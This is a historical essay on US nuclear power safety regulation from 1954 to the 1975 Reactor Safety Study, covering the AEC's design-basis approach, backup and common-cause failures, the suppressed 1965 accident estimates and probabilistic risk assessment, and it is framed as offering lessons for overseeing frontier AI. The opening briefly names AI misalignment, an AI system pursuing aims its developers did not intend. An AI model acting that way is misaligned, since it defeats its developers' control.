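# Nuclear Power Safety Before and After Three Mile Island, and What It Suggests for AI Oversight

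## How reactors can fail, and how they were regulated before 1979

Nuclear power safety means keeping a reactor's radioactive material away from people. In the United States it became a civilian matter in 1954, when Congress opened atomic energy to private companies. For the next two decades one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), decided what counted as safe, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over that job in January 1975. Engineers at the agencies, the national laboratories and the manufacturers spent years studying how a plant could fail before the first serious accident at a large commercial plant, which happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

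That order of events makes it possible to check whether the failures people described in advance included the ones that later happened, and whether describing them did any good. A 2013 inquiry examined the same questions with artificial intelligence in mind. They have become more pressing since, because legislators are now drafting rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One hazard under consideration is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Like the AEC in the 1950s, legislators have to write most of the rules before the worst accidents happen, if they happen at all.

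### From the core to the turbine

A nuclear plant boils water to turn a turbine, and *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) compares it to a teakettle. The heat comes from the core, where thin metal tubes called cladding hold uranium pellets. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases heat and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods containing boron or cadmium absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core stops the reaction.

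In a pressurised-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, heat passes through two separate circuits of water. Electric pumps push the first circuit's water through the core. This water is kept at about 2,000 pounds per square inch, which the NRC puts at more than 60 times the pressure in a car tyre, so it stays liquid at normal operating temperatures. From the core it flows to a steam generator, where it boils the water in the second circuit. The steam drives the turbine, and a condenser then turns it back into water to be reused. The pumps run on power from the electrical grid. If the grid fails, other pumps powered by the plant's own diesel generators can supply emergency cooling water, as NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors* explains.

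In the other American type, the boiling-water reactor, water turns to steam in the reactor vessel itself, without a second circuit, according to *Nuclear explained*, a guide from the federal Energy Information Administration. A loss of cooling water endangers both types for the same reason.

### Why a reactor that is off can still melt

The reason is decay heat. Splitting uranium leaves behind fragments, called fission products, which are themselves radioactive and go on giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. Control rods have no effect on them. At the moment of shutdown, Walker writes, decay heat is about 7 per cent of the reactor's earlier power. It then falls, quickly at first and afterwards very slowly. Brigham Young University's *Lecture 17 notes* give an approximate formula:

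P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, t the seconds since shutdown and T the seconds the reactor had been running. For a core that has run for a year, the formula gives about 1.1 per cent of P₀ after an hour, 0.5 per cent after a day and 0.25 per cent after a week. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so an hour after shutdown its core is still producing more than 30 megawatts of heat, which operators have no way to turn down.

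Water has to carry that heat away. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe in the first circuit breaks or some other opening lets the water out. The pressure drops, and water that had stayed liquid only because of the pressure flashes into steam and rushes out. The control rods go in, but if the emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps and tanks, does not replace the lost water, the level sinks below the top of the fuel. The uncovered cladding heats up. It may swell and block the channels between the tubes, or turn brittle and shatter. Hot cladding also reacts chemically with steam, which adds heat. Eventually the fuel melts, and molten fuel can get through the steel vessel that holds the core. The containment, the sealed steel and concrete building around the reactor, is then the remaining barrier between the fission products and the public.

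### Planning from imagined accidents

The AEC had to judge, with very little information, whether plants that did not yet exist would avoid this. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists some of what was not known in the 1950s, including what radiation does to reactor materials, how long metals last under stress in a reactor, and how water reacts with uranium. C. Rogers McCullough chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviewed each application. In 1956 he told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

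*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two unsuccessful attempts in the mid-1960s to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. The Planning Research Corporation, working from scanty operating data, estimated that the probability was no higher than one in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). That ceiling would permit two major accidents a year in a future fleet of 1,000 reactors. A short record without accidents can show that accidents are not very common, but it is too little evidence to show that they are rare. The second estimate combined failure data with opinion and put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion reactor-years, a 100-million-fold range. The regulatory staff reasonably concluded that the estimates were useless.

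So the AEC set aside how often accidents might happen and asked whether a plant would survive the worst accident its experts thought credible. This was the design-basis accident, which the NRC's *No Undue Risk* defines as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. Anything the experts judged possible but too unlikely to plan for was "beyond design basis". For water-cooled reactors, the central case was a clean break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, with water pouring from both ends. The AEC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, adopted in 1971, made that break the upper limit of its definition of a loss-of-coolant accident. An applicant calculated what would follow, using pessimistic assumptions at each step and generous margins to make up for missing data, and showed that the plant would withstand the accident.

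This approach is useful because it needs no probabilities, reviewers can check it, and it forces designers to think through a terrible accident in detail. But it assumes that a plant able to survive the largest break can survive all the smaller ones, which is true only if a small accident is a mild version of a big one. A small leak may instead develop slowly and along a different path, with people intervening. General Electric, one of the two leading reactor manufacturers, argued in the debates after 1966 that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Wellock calls the argument prescient, although the company had an interest in the outcome because it wanted easier containment requirements in return for more reliable emergency cooling.

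### Backups, and barriers behind the backups

A second rule, the single-failure rule, required a safety system to do its job in an accident even if any one of its components failed. Suppose one pump is enough to keep the core covered after a pipe break. The designer must consider the break once with the grid dead and once with the plant's own generators dead, and in each case assume that one further component fails. The plant therefore needs at least two pumps and two ways of powering them. The rule came to cover more systems as reactors grew. According to Wellock, a 1965 draft of the design criteria applied it to the shutdown systems, and a 1967 draft extended it to electric power, the removal of decay heat, and the cooling of the core and containment. The definition was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* in August 2026.

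A backup provides less protection if it can fail from the same cause as the equipment it backs up. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10,000 attempts. That figure no longer holds if one fire can burn through the cables to both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Wellock mentions one at a West German reactor, where a manufacturing defect disabled the emergency shutdown relays, including the backups. The AEC knew about the problem. In its 1971 criteria, it told designers to vary the equipment in the shutdown systems "to the extent practical", but acknowledged that it had not yet worked out specific requirements for several matters, including "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" and the size and type of pipe breaks to be considered.

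In addition to backups, reactors relied on defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers so that no single failure harms the public. NRC's *Defense in Depth* traces the phrase to the trench systems of the First World War. A 1957 AEC study applied the idea to reactors, saying that even if the core were destroyed, the public would be safe unless "two additional lines of defense" also failed. The NRC (2016) treats those words as central to the idea. In a typical plant, the fuel and its cladding trap many of the fission products, the steel vessel around the core is three to ten inches thick, and the containment surrounds everything. Distance from cities was once a barrier too. During the 1960s, utilities pressed to build closer to cities and the AEC became more willing to approve suburban sites, so plants had to rely more on built-in safety equipment.

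Although much depended on defence in depth, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that the term "has not always been used or defined consistently". In practice it mostly meant hardware. The AEC's 1971 criterion on control rooms limited the radiation dose to the people inside and required equipment for shutting the reactor down from elsewhere. It set no standard for whether operators could tell from their instruments what kind of accident was happening.

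### One agency with two jobs

The 1954 Atomic Energy Act made the AEC responsible for both encouraging a nuclear industry and protecting the public from it, in addition to the agency's weapons work. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby expressed a common view inside the agency when he worried that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

A case from the following year shows how the two duties could conflict. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a far less familiar design than the water-cooled types, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported internally that there was not enough information to assure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he had already accepted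 an invitation to the groundbreaking. The AEC declined to give the safeguards committee's report to the governor of Michigan, and in August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to grant a construction permit, which they called "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance explained that waiting for reasonable assurance might delay a very important programme.

The law allowed a reactor to be built before all its safety questions were settled, because licensing had two steps, a permit to build and later a licence to operate. Walker and Wellock think the AEC found growth more urgent than safety, though not more important, and assumed that scientists would answer the safety questions in time. That reading seems fair, and more worrying than simple negligence, because conscientious people can put off safety questions this way for years.

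Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The new plants were much bigger: manufacturers were selling designs of 800 and 1,000 megawatts when operating experience extended only to about 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its licensing and inspection caseload by about 600 per cent, so each person had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Utilities complained bitterly about the delay, while reviewers faced safety questions that had never come up with the smaller plants.

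By 1973 hardly anyone defended the arrangement. Critics thought the AEC was too close to the industry, the industry hoped a separate regulator would win more public trust and issue licences faster, and the AEC's own chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, endorsed the break-up. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. It had no duty to promote nuclear power, which removed the conflict of interest, and it had an office for safety research that the law required. Nearly all of its roughly 2,000 staff came from the AEC's regulatory side. It also kept the AEC's design criteria, including the method of judging designs against imagined accidents and single failures.

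### Four questions for each case

"Did they see it coming?" is too blunt a question to put to this history, since a warning can get lost at several points between the person who has it and the person at the controls. It helps to ask four narrower ones about each accident or near miss:

1. Did anyone describe the failure mode, the particular way in which the system went wrong, beforehand?
2. Did the people responsible judge it likely enough to matter?
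3. Did it change designs or rules?
4. Did the people running the system know of it?

By 1971 the AEC had described in print that backup systems could fail together, and it considered this serious enough to list. But it had only a partial rule for the problem, and the design criteria did not cover what a plant's operators should know about it.

The questions are easier to answer for failures than for successes. When a backup pump starts on demand, the event is recorded in a maintenance log, and no commission investigates it. The Humboldt Bay plant in California began operating in 1962, and by 1976 regulators had required 64 safety upgrades there. Perhaps some of them prevented an accident, or perhaps none did, and plant owners at the time doubted that many such changes were worth the money. A history based on accidents and near misses will therefore make early safety work look worse than it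 was, by an amount that nobody can measure. The closest thing to direct evidence of success is equipment that was added because of an analysis and later worked in a real emergency.

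## Planning for the largest pipe break, 1957 to 1973

Much of the equipment that could supply such evidence was developed out of worry about one accident, a clean break of the largest cooling pipe. The AEC had first asked a cruder question, prompted by insurance, about how much harm a reactor could do if its radioactive contents escaped. Private insurers would cover a plant for at most $60 million, and manufacturers warned that the industry would not grow without more. Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, which would add $500 million in government coverage. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, wanted to know how likely a major accident was and how bad it could be.

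### The 1957 study

The AEC passed the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The resulting AEC report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, was delivered in March 1957. It examined three accident cases for a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. In the worst case, emergency cooling and containment both failed, about half of the core's fission products escaped, and the weather was highly unfavourable. For this case, WASH-740 gave upper estimates of 3,400 people killed, 43,000 injured and property damage worth $7 billion. The property damage was more than 12 times the insurance that the proposed law would provide, but Congress passed the law with little debate.

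WASH-740 gave no firm probability for such an accident. It called the chance "exceedingly low", and Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, reports that its best guess was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. That was honest, but it left people with little besides the estimated 3,400 deaths for judging how much to worry.

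### The update that stayed in the files

In 1964, with Price-Anderson due to expire in three years, Congressman Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked in passing whether the AEC would update the study. The AEC agreed. Clifford Beck, its deputy director of regulation, chaired a steering committee, and Brookhaven redid the calculations. Some committee members expected better results because engineers had seven more years of experience and new safety equipment.

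Brookhaven's team, led by the engineer Kenneth Downes, produced far worse numbers. It again looked for the worst accident that nobody could show to be impossible. In its scenario, the core of a plant supplying 1,000 megawatts of electricity melted and fell to the bottom of its vessel, the safety equipment failed, and the containment had a large hole in it. A bigger reactor holds more fission products, and one estimate came to 45,000 deaths. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives 100,000 injuries. The team put the damage at $17 billion and thought the accident could contaminate between 10,000 and 100,000 square kilometres. It soon dropped the casualty figures from its drafts because it considered them too uncertain and too likely to cause alarm.

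The insurance law put the AEC in an awkward position when it estimated the harm a reactor accident could do. If its analysts assumed that the containment and safety equipment worked, so little radioactivity would leave the site that government insurance would seem unnecessary. If they assumed that everything failed, the coal industry could use the frightening estimate in its campaign against nuclear subsidies.

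The AEC obtained the two estimates of the mid-1960s because Beck hoped that a low probability would offset the damage figures. From records covering 1,500 reactor-years, the Planning Research Corporation concluded with 95 per cent certainty that the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a reactor was no more than one in 500. A standard calculation gives a similar ceiling if no catastrophe occurred in that time. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^1500, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about one in 500. The company believed that the real risk was smaller, but it warned that a rate of one in 500 would raise "serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors". By the same calculation, showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of running 1,000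 plants.

The second estimate was far more optimistic. Wellock points out that even at its most pessimistic figure, one in 100 million, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. Yet Beck noted in his own draft that there had been hundreds of minor incidents in the previous seven years, as well as cracks and corrosion that could in several cases have led to serious accidents. The staff could use neither estimate, because the first was too weak to reassure anyone and nobody could check the second.

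Beck proposed to give Congress a short summary without numbers and to publish the details some months later. He also showed the drafts to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, whose safety committee wanted the whole study reduced to a few bland phrases. John Palfrey, an AEC commissioner, argued for publication. He said the agency was willing to consider reactors in cities while telling Congress that the risk was too great for the companies to carry, and that hiding the study would make this look worse. But in June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter with no figures in it. Seaborg wrote that accidents were less likely than before but the damage could be "substantially more", and that both points strengthened the case for extending the insurance. Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal to print nothing about the study. When the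 anti-nuclear campaigner David Pesonen asked for a copy, Palfrey, who had argued for publication, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". According to WISE International, a campaign group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an organisation critical of the AEC, forced the study's release in 1973 with a freedom-of-information request.

The AEC had reasons for not publishing the update. The figures depended on every safeguard failing at once, opponents were sure to quote them without the assumptions, and the update contained no new method that engineers needed. Walker largely accepts that last point but still calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised", partly because the industry and the AEC's opponents already knew about the work. Incentives explain the decision better than these reasons do. Publication threatened the industry's orders and the AEC's programme, and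 nobody with a say in the decision stood to gain from publishing. Even the two officials who had wanted some form of publication ended up helping to conceal the study. This could happen without anyone being especially dishonest at the start. A conclusion useful for safety also went unpublished. Downes had told the industry's committee that the findings meant "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards".

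### Molten fuel and the containment

In the update's worst case, the containment was open by chance, for example because a door had been left open. The core melt and the opening were independent events, so an analyst could multiply their probabilities. If, for illustration, a core melted once in 10,000 reactor-years and the building was open one time in 100, a large release would occur once in a million reactor-years.

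In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards realised that in a big reactor a core melt could cause the containment to fail. A review from the American Nuclear Society dates the change using a history of the committee by David Okrent, a physicist who served on it. Minutes from November 1965 still treat the two events as independent, but by June 1966 a subcommittee was discussing what a large mass of molten fuel would do inside the containment. Decay heat increases with a reactor's power, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containments in proportion. The fuel might melt through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, a problem that became known as the "China syndrome", after the joke that the fuel would keep going to China. It might also set off a steam explosion or release gases that could explode. In the made-up example, the estimated rate of large releases rises from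 one in a million reactor-years to as much as one in 10,000, although the plant has not changed.

The committee wanted more reliable emergency cooling and designs that could hold a melted core if the cooling failed. It drafted a letter asking for vigorous research on both, with results within two years. Seaborg feared the letter's effect on the industry, so the commissioners asked the committee not to send it and offered a task force instead. The committee gave way, although some members complained that they had approved two new plants on the understanding that the letter would be sent.

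General Electric wanted to rely on the pumps, and Robert Richards, one of its executives, mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief that the containment provided protection". Beck answered that the company did not see the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". Beck had the stronger argument on containment, since a second barrier of a different kind still helps if engineers are wrong about the first. The AEC kept its containment rules and came to depend on emergency cooling as well. General Electric's complaint about small mishaps was part of a larger proposal that designers study a whole range of accidents instead of a few chosen ones. The company had the stronger case here, but the AEC did not adopt the proposal.

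The task force, led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, drew half of its 12 members from industry. Its findings, published in October 1967, were the first official public admission that a loss-of-coolant accident could end with a breached containment, though the AEC's press release did not mention this. The members examined the largest pipe break and concluded that "sufficient reliance" could be placed on existing emergency cooling. They recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that might survive a melted core. The AEC's regulatory staff thought them too optimistic about the cooling. Even so, the draft design criteria also came to rely more on it. The 1965 draft required a containment that would hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, but by 1967 the criteria required only a "substantial margin".

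Since the early 1960s the AEC had been planning a small test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT, whose final experiment was to drain the coolant and let the core melt. In 1967, in line with its new policy, the agency redirected LOFT to test whether emergency cooling would prevent melting. This made sense because public safety now depended on the cooling, but it turned research away from molten cores just after engineers had discovered how little they knew about them. The Atomic Industrial Forum thought research on molten cores was unnecessary, since "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

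The cooling tests then fell far behind schedule. The AEC had hoped to have LOFT ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it did not expect the main experiments before late 1974. Redesign nearly stopped construction for two years, the contractor managed the work poorly, and the AEC moved money to the fast breeder reactor, which was meant to produce more fuel than it used. The AEC's annual spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. When the AEC asked for more, the government's budget office asked why it needed more safety research on reactors it was already licensing as safe. The question was awkward because arguing for more research weakened the AEC's case for granting the licences.

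### One in 1,000, or one in 400 trillion

Less confidence in the containment also meant that more depended on the control rods. Small upsets, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, happened about once a year at a typical plant, and the rods were supposed to shut the reactor down each time. If the rods failed to go in, power and pressure could climb quickly and the core might melt. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safeguards committee, estimated that shutdown systems would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have about one such failure a year. Epler argued that by ignoring the molten-core problem, the industry had made this one system carry "the entire burden of protecting the public".

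General Electric claimed the odds were less than one in 400 trillion, 400 billion times smaller than Epler's estimate. Epler had allowed for common-cause failures like the one in the West German relays, and General Electric's figure is believable only if such failures almost never happen. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, called the figure "nonsense" and accused the company of using "fake probabilities". According to Wellock, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the risk between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so Epler's estimate was typical.

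The dispute pushed the AEC's staff to set an informal target for the first time. Major accidents of all kinds combined should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, and any single kind no more than once in ten million. No operating record could show that a plant met this target. The argument over shutdown systems went on for another 15 years.

### The cooling tests

By 1970 utilities had ordered dozens of large plants whose safety case depended on emergency cooling. According to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, nobody had tested a loss-of-coolant accident in a large reactor. That November and December, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a model with a nine-inch core, compared with 144 inches in a commercial reactor. They heated the core electrically, let the water escape through a break and turned on the emergency supply. Steam pressure held the emergency water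 back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

This did not prove that a real system would fail. The model had a single cooling loop where commercial reactors had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. One of the scientists said they felt fairly sure of flooding a real core but could not say how much margin there was. The failure of the computer models to predict the result was more serious, because the AEC depended on similar calculations to judge whether a plant was safe.

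Meanwhile, researchers at Oak Ridge were finding that hot fuel cladding could more than double in size and block the flow of water. Industry tests had suggested an increase of no more than 60 per cent. In the Oak Ridge tests, cladding turned brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, or 35 minutes at 1,950, although manufacturers claimed it would hold up to 2,700.

In March 1971 the AEC's director of regulation, Harold Price, told the safeguards committee that the staff might be unable to vouch for the emergency cooling at several plants awaiting permits or licences. Price put Hanauer in charge of a review. Hanauer soon learned that technicians had taken the test model apart and had no money to put it back together, and that eight of the 12 researchers on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs. The AEC kept the results from the public, and from the Joint Committee until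 two of the committee's members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* broke the story on 26 May.

The AEC had more than 50 plant applications under review, several regions were short of electricity, and Seaborg was winning President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The agency's leaders also believed that the technical problem was manageable. On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the agency issued interim rules for every plant. Cladding had to stay below 2,300 degrees, and designers had to assume that any emergency water injected during the first rush of escaping coolant would be lost. The second requirement came directly from the Idaho tests, whose results had become public less than a month earlier.

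To avoid arguing the matter again at each plant, the AEC called a general hearing. It opened in January 1972, lasted 125 days and produced 22,380 pages of transcript. A coalition of critics questioned the AEC's experts under oath. Their technical adviser, Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, had no training in nuclear engineering but had studied the subject closely. When Ford asked Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor research, which experiments supported one assumption about heat transfer, Shaw could not recall. Walker records that Shaw had forbidden researchers on emergency cooling to discuss their work with the AEC's own regulators.

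The hearing also showed that people on the AEC's staff and at its laboratories doubted the interim rules. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman of "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations" that had not been checked against a full-scale experiment. The critics did not win every point, and some of the doubters admitted errors in their figures when industry lawyers questioned them. But a Westinghouse official told Ford privately that the hearing was having a "good effect" on the company, which redesigned its fuel to run cooler in an accident.

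The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius), required that a damaged core keep a shape that water could still cool, and set stricter requirements for computer analysis. The AEC staff expected some plants to lose up to 20 per cent of their power. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought cuts of at least 50 per cent were necessary, while the industry complained of ruinous costs for little extra safety. The public dispute that the AEC had tried to avoid led to a stricter rule but badly damaged the agency's reputation.

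### What the work achieved and what it crowded out

The planning left plants better protected. In 1966 some operating plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling, and by 1973 federal rules required it and set limits for its performance. Every large plant still had a containment, although the industry's leading advocate of probabilistic methods would have accepted a weaker one. The safeguards committee also had a less noticed success. In November 1965 it warned that the steel vessel around the core might rupture. Manufacturers were scornful, and one spokesman put the possibility of a massive failure at "zero". The AEC nevertheless drew up stricter guidelines for building and inspecting vessels, and the engineers' standards body adopted several of them. By 1968 the committee was satisfied that quality had improved a good deal. Better inspection was a specific and affordable remedy. The committee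 also asked for designs that could survive a ruptured vessel, but without success.

Planning for the largest pipe break left other safety questions understudied. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry group reviewing the research programme, objected that the AEC was preparing for sudden, complete pipe breaks when "things don't break that way". The industry had an interest in this argument because it wanted less research, but the argument fits General Electric's point about small mishaps. When the largest pipe breaks, the core can overheat within seconds, so automatic equipment has to do nearly everything. Analysts who concentrate on that accident have little reason to ask what operators would see, believe and do during a slow leak. Walker finds that the AEC and its successor gave much lower priority to safety questions that did not involve hardware. Three Mile Island had both the pumps and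 the containment in 1979, but a small leak and how the operators interpreted it mattered most in the accident there.

A broader survey of accidents, including small ones, came about partly because of the 1965 update that the AEC had hidden. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it, the agency refused but promised a completely new study, and this time it meant to include the probabilities.

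## The Reactor Safety Study and its critics, 1972 to 1979

According to Wellock, the AEC first planned to spend about $200,000 on the promised study and assign it to a few of its regulatory staff, who had dozens of licence applications to review and made no progress. The agency's position worsened in 1971, when a federal appeals court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than expert judgement to support the AEC's claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to include in those reviews. By early 1972 the hearing on emergency cooling was making the AEC look like a promoter of nuclear power with little interest in safety.

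In March 1972 Hanauer, who had led the review of emergency cooling, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen thought that faster computers and a growing record of equipment failures made it possible to estimate the risk of a major accident. Hanauer agreed but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

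Rasmussen led the work part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. Over three years, 60 people spent 70 person-years on the study, which cost about $4 million. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. This method traces chains of failures and multiplies their probabilities to estimate how often accidents will happen. The team modelled the first unit at Surry in Virginia, a pressurised-water reactor of 788 megawatts, and the second unit at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling-water reactor of 1,065 megawatts. They were the largest plants of each type about to start up.

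The AEC's leaders wanted a reassuring result. Its general manager expected the study to "bury" WASH-740, the 1957 report with the estimate of 3,400 deaths. Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, resisted any study of consequences and said he would oppose it if it showed a single death. He relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects would happen once in a million reactor-years. The AEC had long assumed that figure, and Rasmussen's team had not yet done much of the analysis meant to test it.

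### Event trees and fault trees

Ordinary licensing analysis did not go much beyond the single-failure rule. Designers had to show that a safety system could lose one component and still work, but they did not have to consider what would follow if the whole system failed. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and tried to estimate its probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the main report, explains the method.

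The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and works forward. At each safety system it splits into two branches, one in which the system works and one in which it fails. To get the probability of a path, analysts multiply the probability of the first event by the probability of each failure that follows, given what has already happened. A simplified tree for a large pipe break covers four systems: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. Since each can work or fail, there are 16 paths. But the pumps cannot run without electricity, so several of those paths are physically impossible, and the team could cut the tree to seven.

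A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose two pumps draw water from a tank through one valve. No water arrives if the valve is shut, or if the first pump and the second pump fail. Analysts multiply the probabilities of independent causes joined by "and". They can add those joined by "or" if the probabilities are small. They trace the causes back to kinds of failure that have been recorded before, such as a motor that does not start or a valve that a maintenance worker forgets to reopen. Engineers had developed the technique for the American missile programme in the early 1960s. Rasmussen's team planned to use only fault trees, but found them poor at describing how several safety systems affect one another. So it used event trees to lay out the accidents and fault trees to supply most of the probabilities.

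One of the team's calculations for Surry shows how the two fit together. It begins with the plant losing power from the grid, which the records suggested would happen about once in five years. Auxiliary pumps then have to send water to the steam generators to carry away decay heat, and the fault tree gave them 1.5 chances in 10,000 of failing. Even then the core could survive if the grid came back within about an hour, but one time in five it would not. The estimate for a core melt by this route is therefore:

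0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that this accident, in which the plant loses power, would cause six core melts in a million reactor-years. About half the time, power would return within three hours, soon enough to run the equipment that protects the containment building. If it did not, the building had about a 60 per cent chance of bursting under pressure. That works out to roughly two large releases of radioactivity in a million reactor-years. Even someone who distrusts these numbers can see from the calculation how to make the plant safer, for example by making the auxiliary pumps less dependent on electricity.

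### When backups fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the analyst has allowed for links between the failures. In the earlier example, two backup pumps each fail once in 100 demands, and both fail together once in 10,000 if their failures are independent (all the numbers are illustrative). Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the same maintenance mistake.

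- Shared failures happen in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands.
- Each pump also fails by itself in 0.009 of demands, so both do so at once in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
- Together these make 0.001081, or about one demand in 900.

The pair fails 11 times as often as it seemed to, although 90 per cent of each pump's failures are still independent. A third pump would not help much if the shared cause disables all three, because they would still fail together about once in 1,000 demands, rather than the once in a million expected if all failures were independent. As a plant adds backups, its safety depends more on shared causes, which are usually what analysts have the least data about.

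The team found some shared causes of failure by studying the plants' layout. Surry's two reactors shared one of their emergency diesel generators. When the grid failed, that generator could serve only one reactor, and the other lost power to some of its auxiliary pumps. This is largely why the fault tree gave 1.5 failures in 10,000 for the auxiliary pumps after a loss of grid power, nearly four times the figure when the grid was working. By then the AEC was discouraging plants from sharing generators between reactors. The team also found that a large pipe break could make a flywheel on one of the main coolant pumps fly apart, and the fragments might disable the emergency cooling needed for that same break.

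These links were relatively easy to handle because an engineer could find them on a drawing. When the team suspected a shared cause but could not identify it, it had to choose a number by other means, and critics later focused on one of those choices.

### Small leaks ahead of the largest break

The team estimated an overall rate of one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. A draft in August 1974 had put it at one in 17,000. Officials had expected one in a million, and Wellock writes that the results were a revelation "even to Rasmussen". For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, the estimate implied a 1-in-200 chance of a core melt each year, or about one in seven over 30 years.

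The breakdown by cause was just as unexpected. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main report, the contributions for the pressurised-water reactor are as follows.

| What starts the accident | Estimated core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Pipe break ½ to 2 inches across | 20 |
| Transients (disturbances that force a shutdown) | about 10 |
| Pipe break 2 to 6 inches across | 6 |
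| Failure of two check valves in a row | 4 |
| Pipe break more than 6 inches across | 3 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.1 |

The large pipe break, which had dominated the AEC's planning, accounts for about 7 per cent of the total, while the two classes of smaller break account for about 60 per cent. The team estimated that the smallest breaks would occur once in 1,000 reactor-years and the largest once in 10,000. A small leak leaves the reactor at high pressure, so it requires a different set of emergency pumps, which were not much more reliable than those for a large break. General Electric had been right to complain in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps.

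Human error, testing and maintenance were important in roughly half of the safety systems the team analysed across the two plants. After a pipe break, for example, the emergency pumps first draw water from a tank, and operators must later reset the system to recirculate water that has collected in the containment. In the large-break calculation, the chance that this second stage would fail depended mostly on whether the operators did this reset properly.

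In the boiling-water reactor, pipe breaks added little risk, and transients caused most of it. A plant shuts down about ten times a year. The team estimated that the systems for removing decay heat would fail 1.6 times in a million shutdowns, which comes to about 16 core melts in a million reactor-years. Failures to shut the reactor down quickly added about ten more.

The check valves at Surry show how useful the method could be. Two valves in a row kept water at 2,250 pounds per square inch out of emergency cooling pipes built for 600. One valve could fail open without anyone noticing. If the second then broke, the pipes would almost certainly burst outside the containment. This would drain the reactor, disable part of its emergency cooling and let radioactivity escape. The accident accounted for only about a tenth of the predicted core melts but was the largest source of serious releases.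 The team calculated that testing each valve every month would make it about 20 times less likely.

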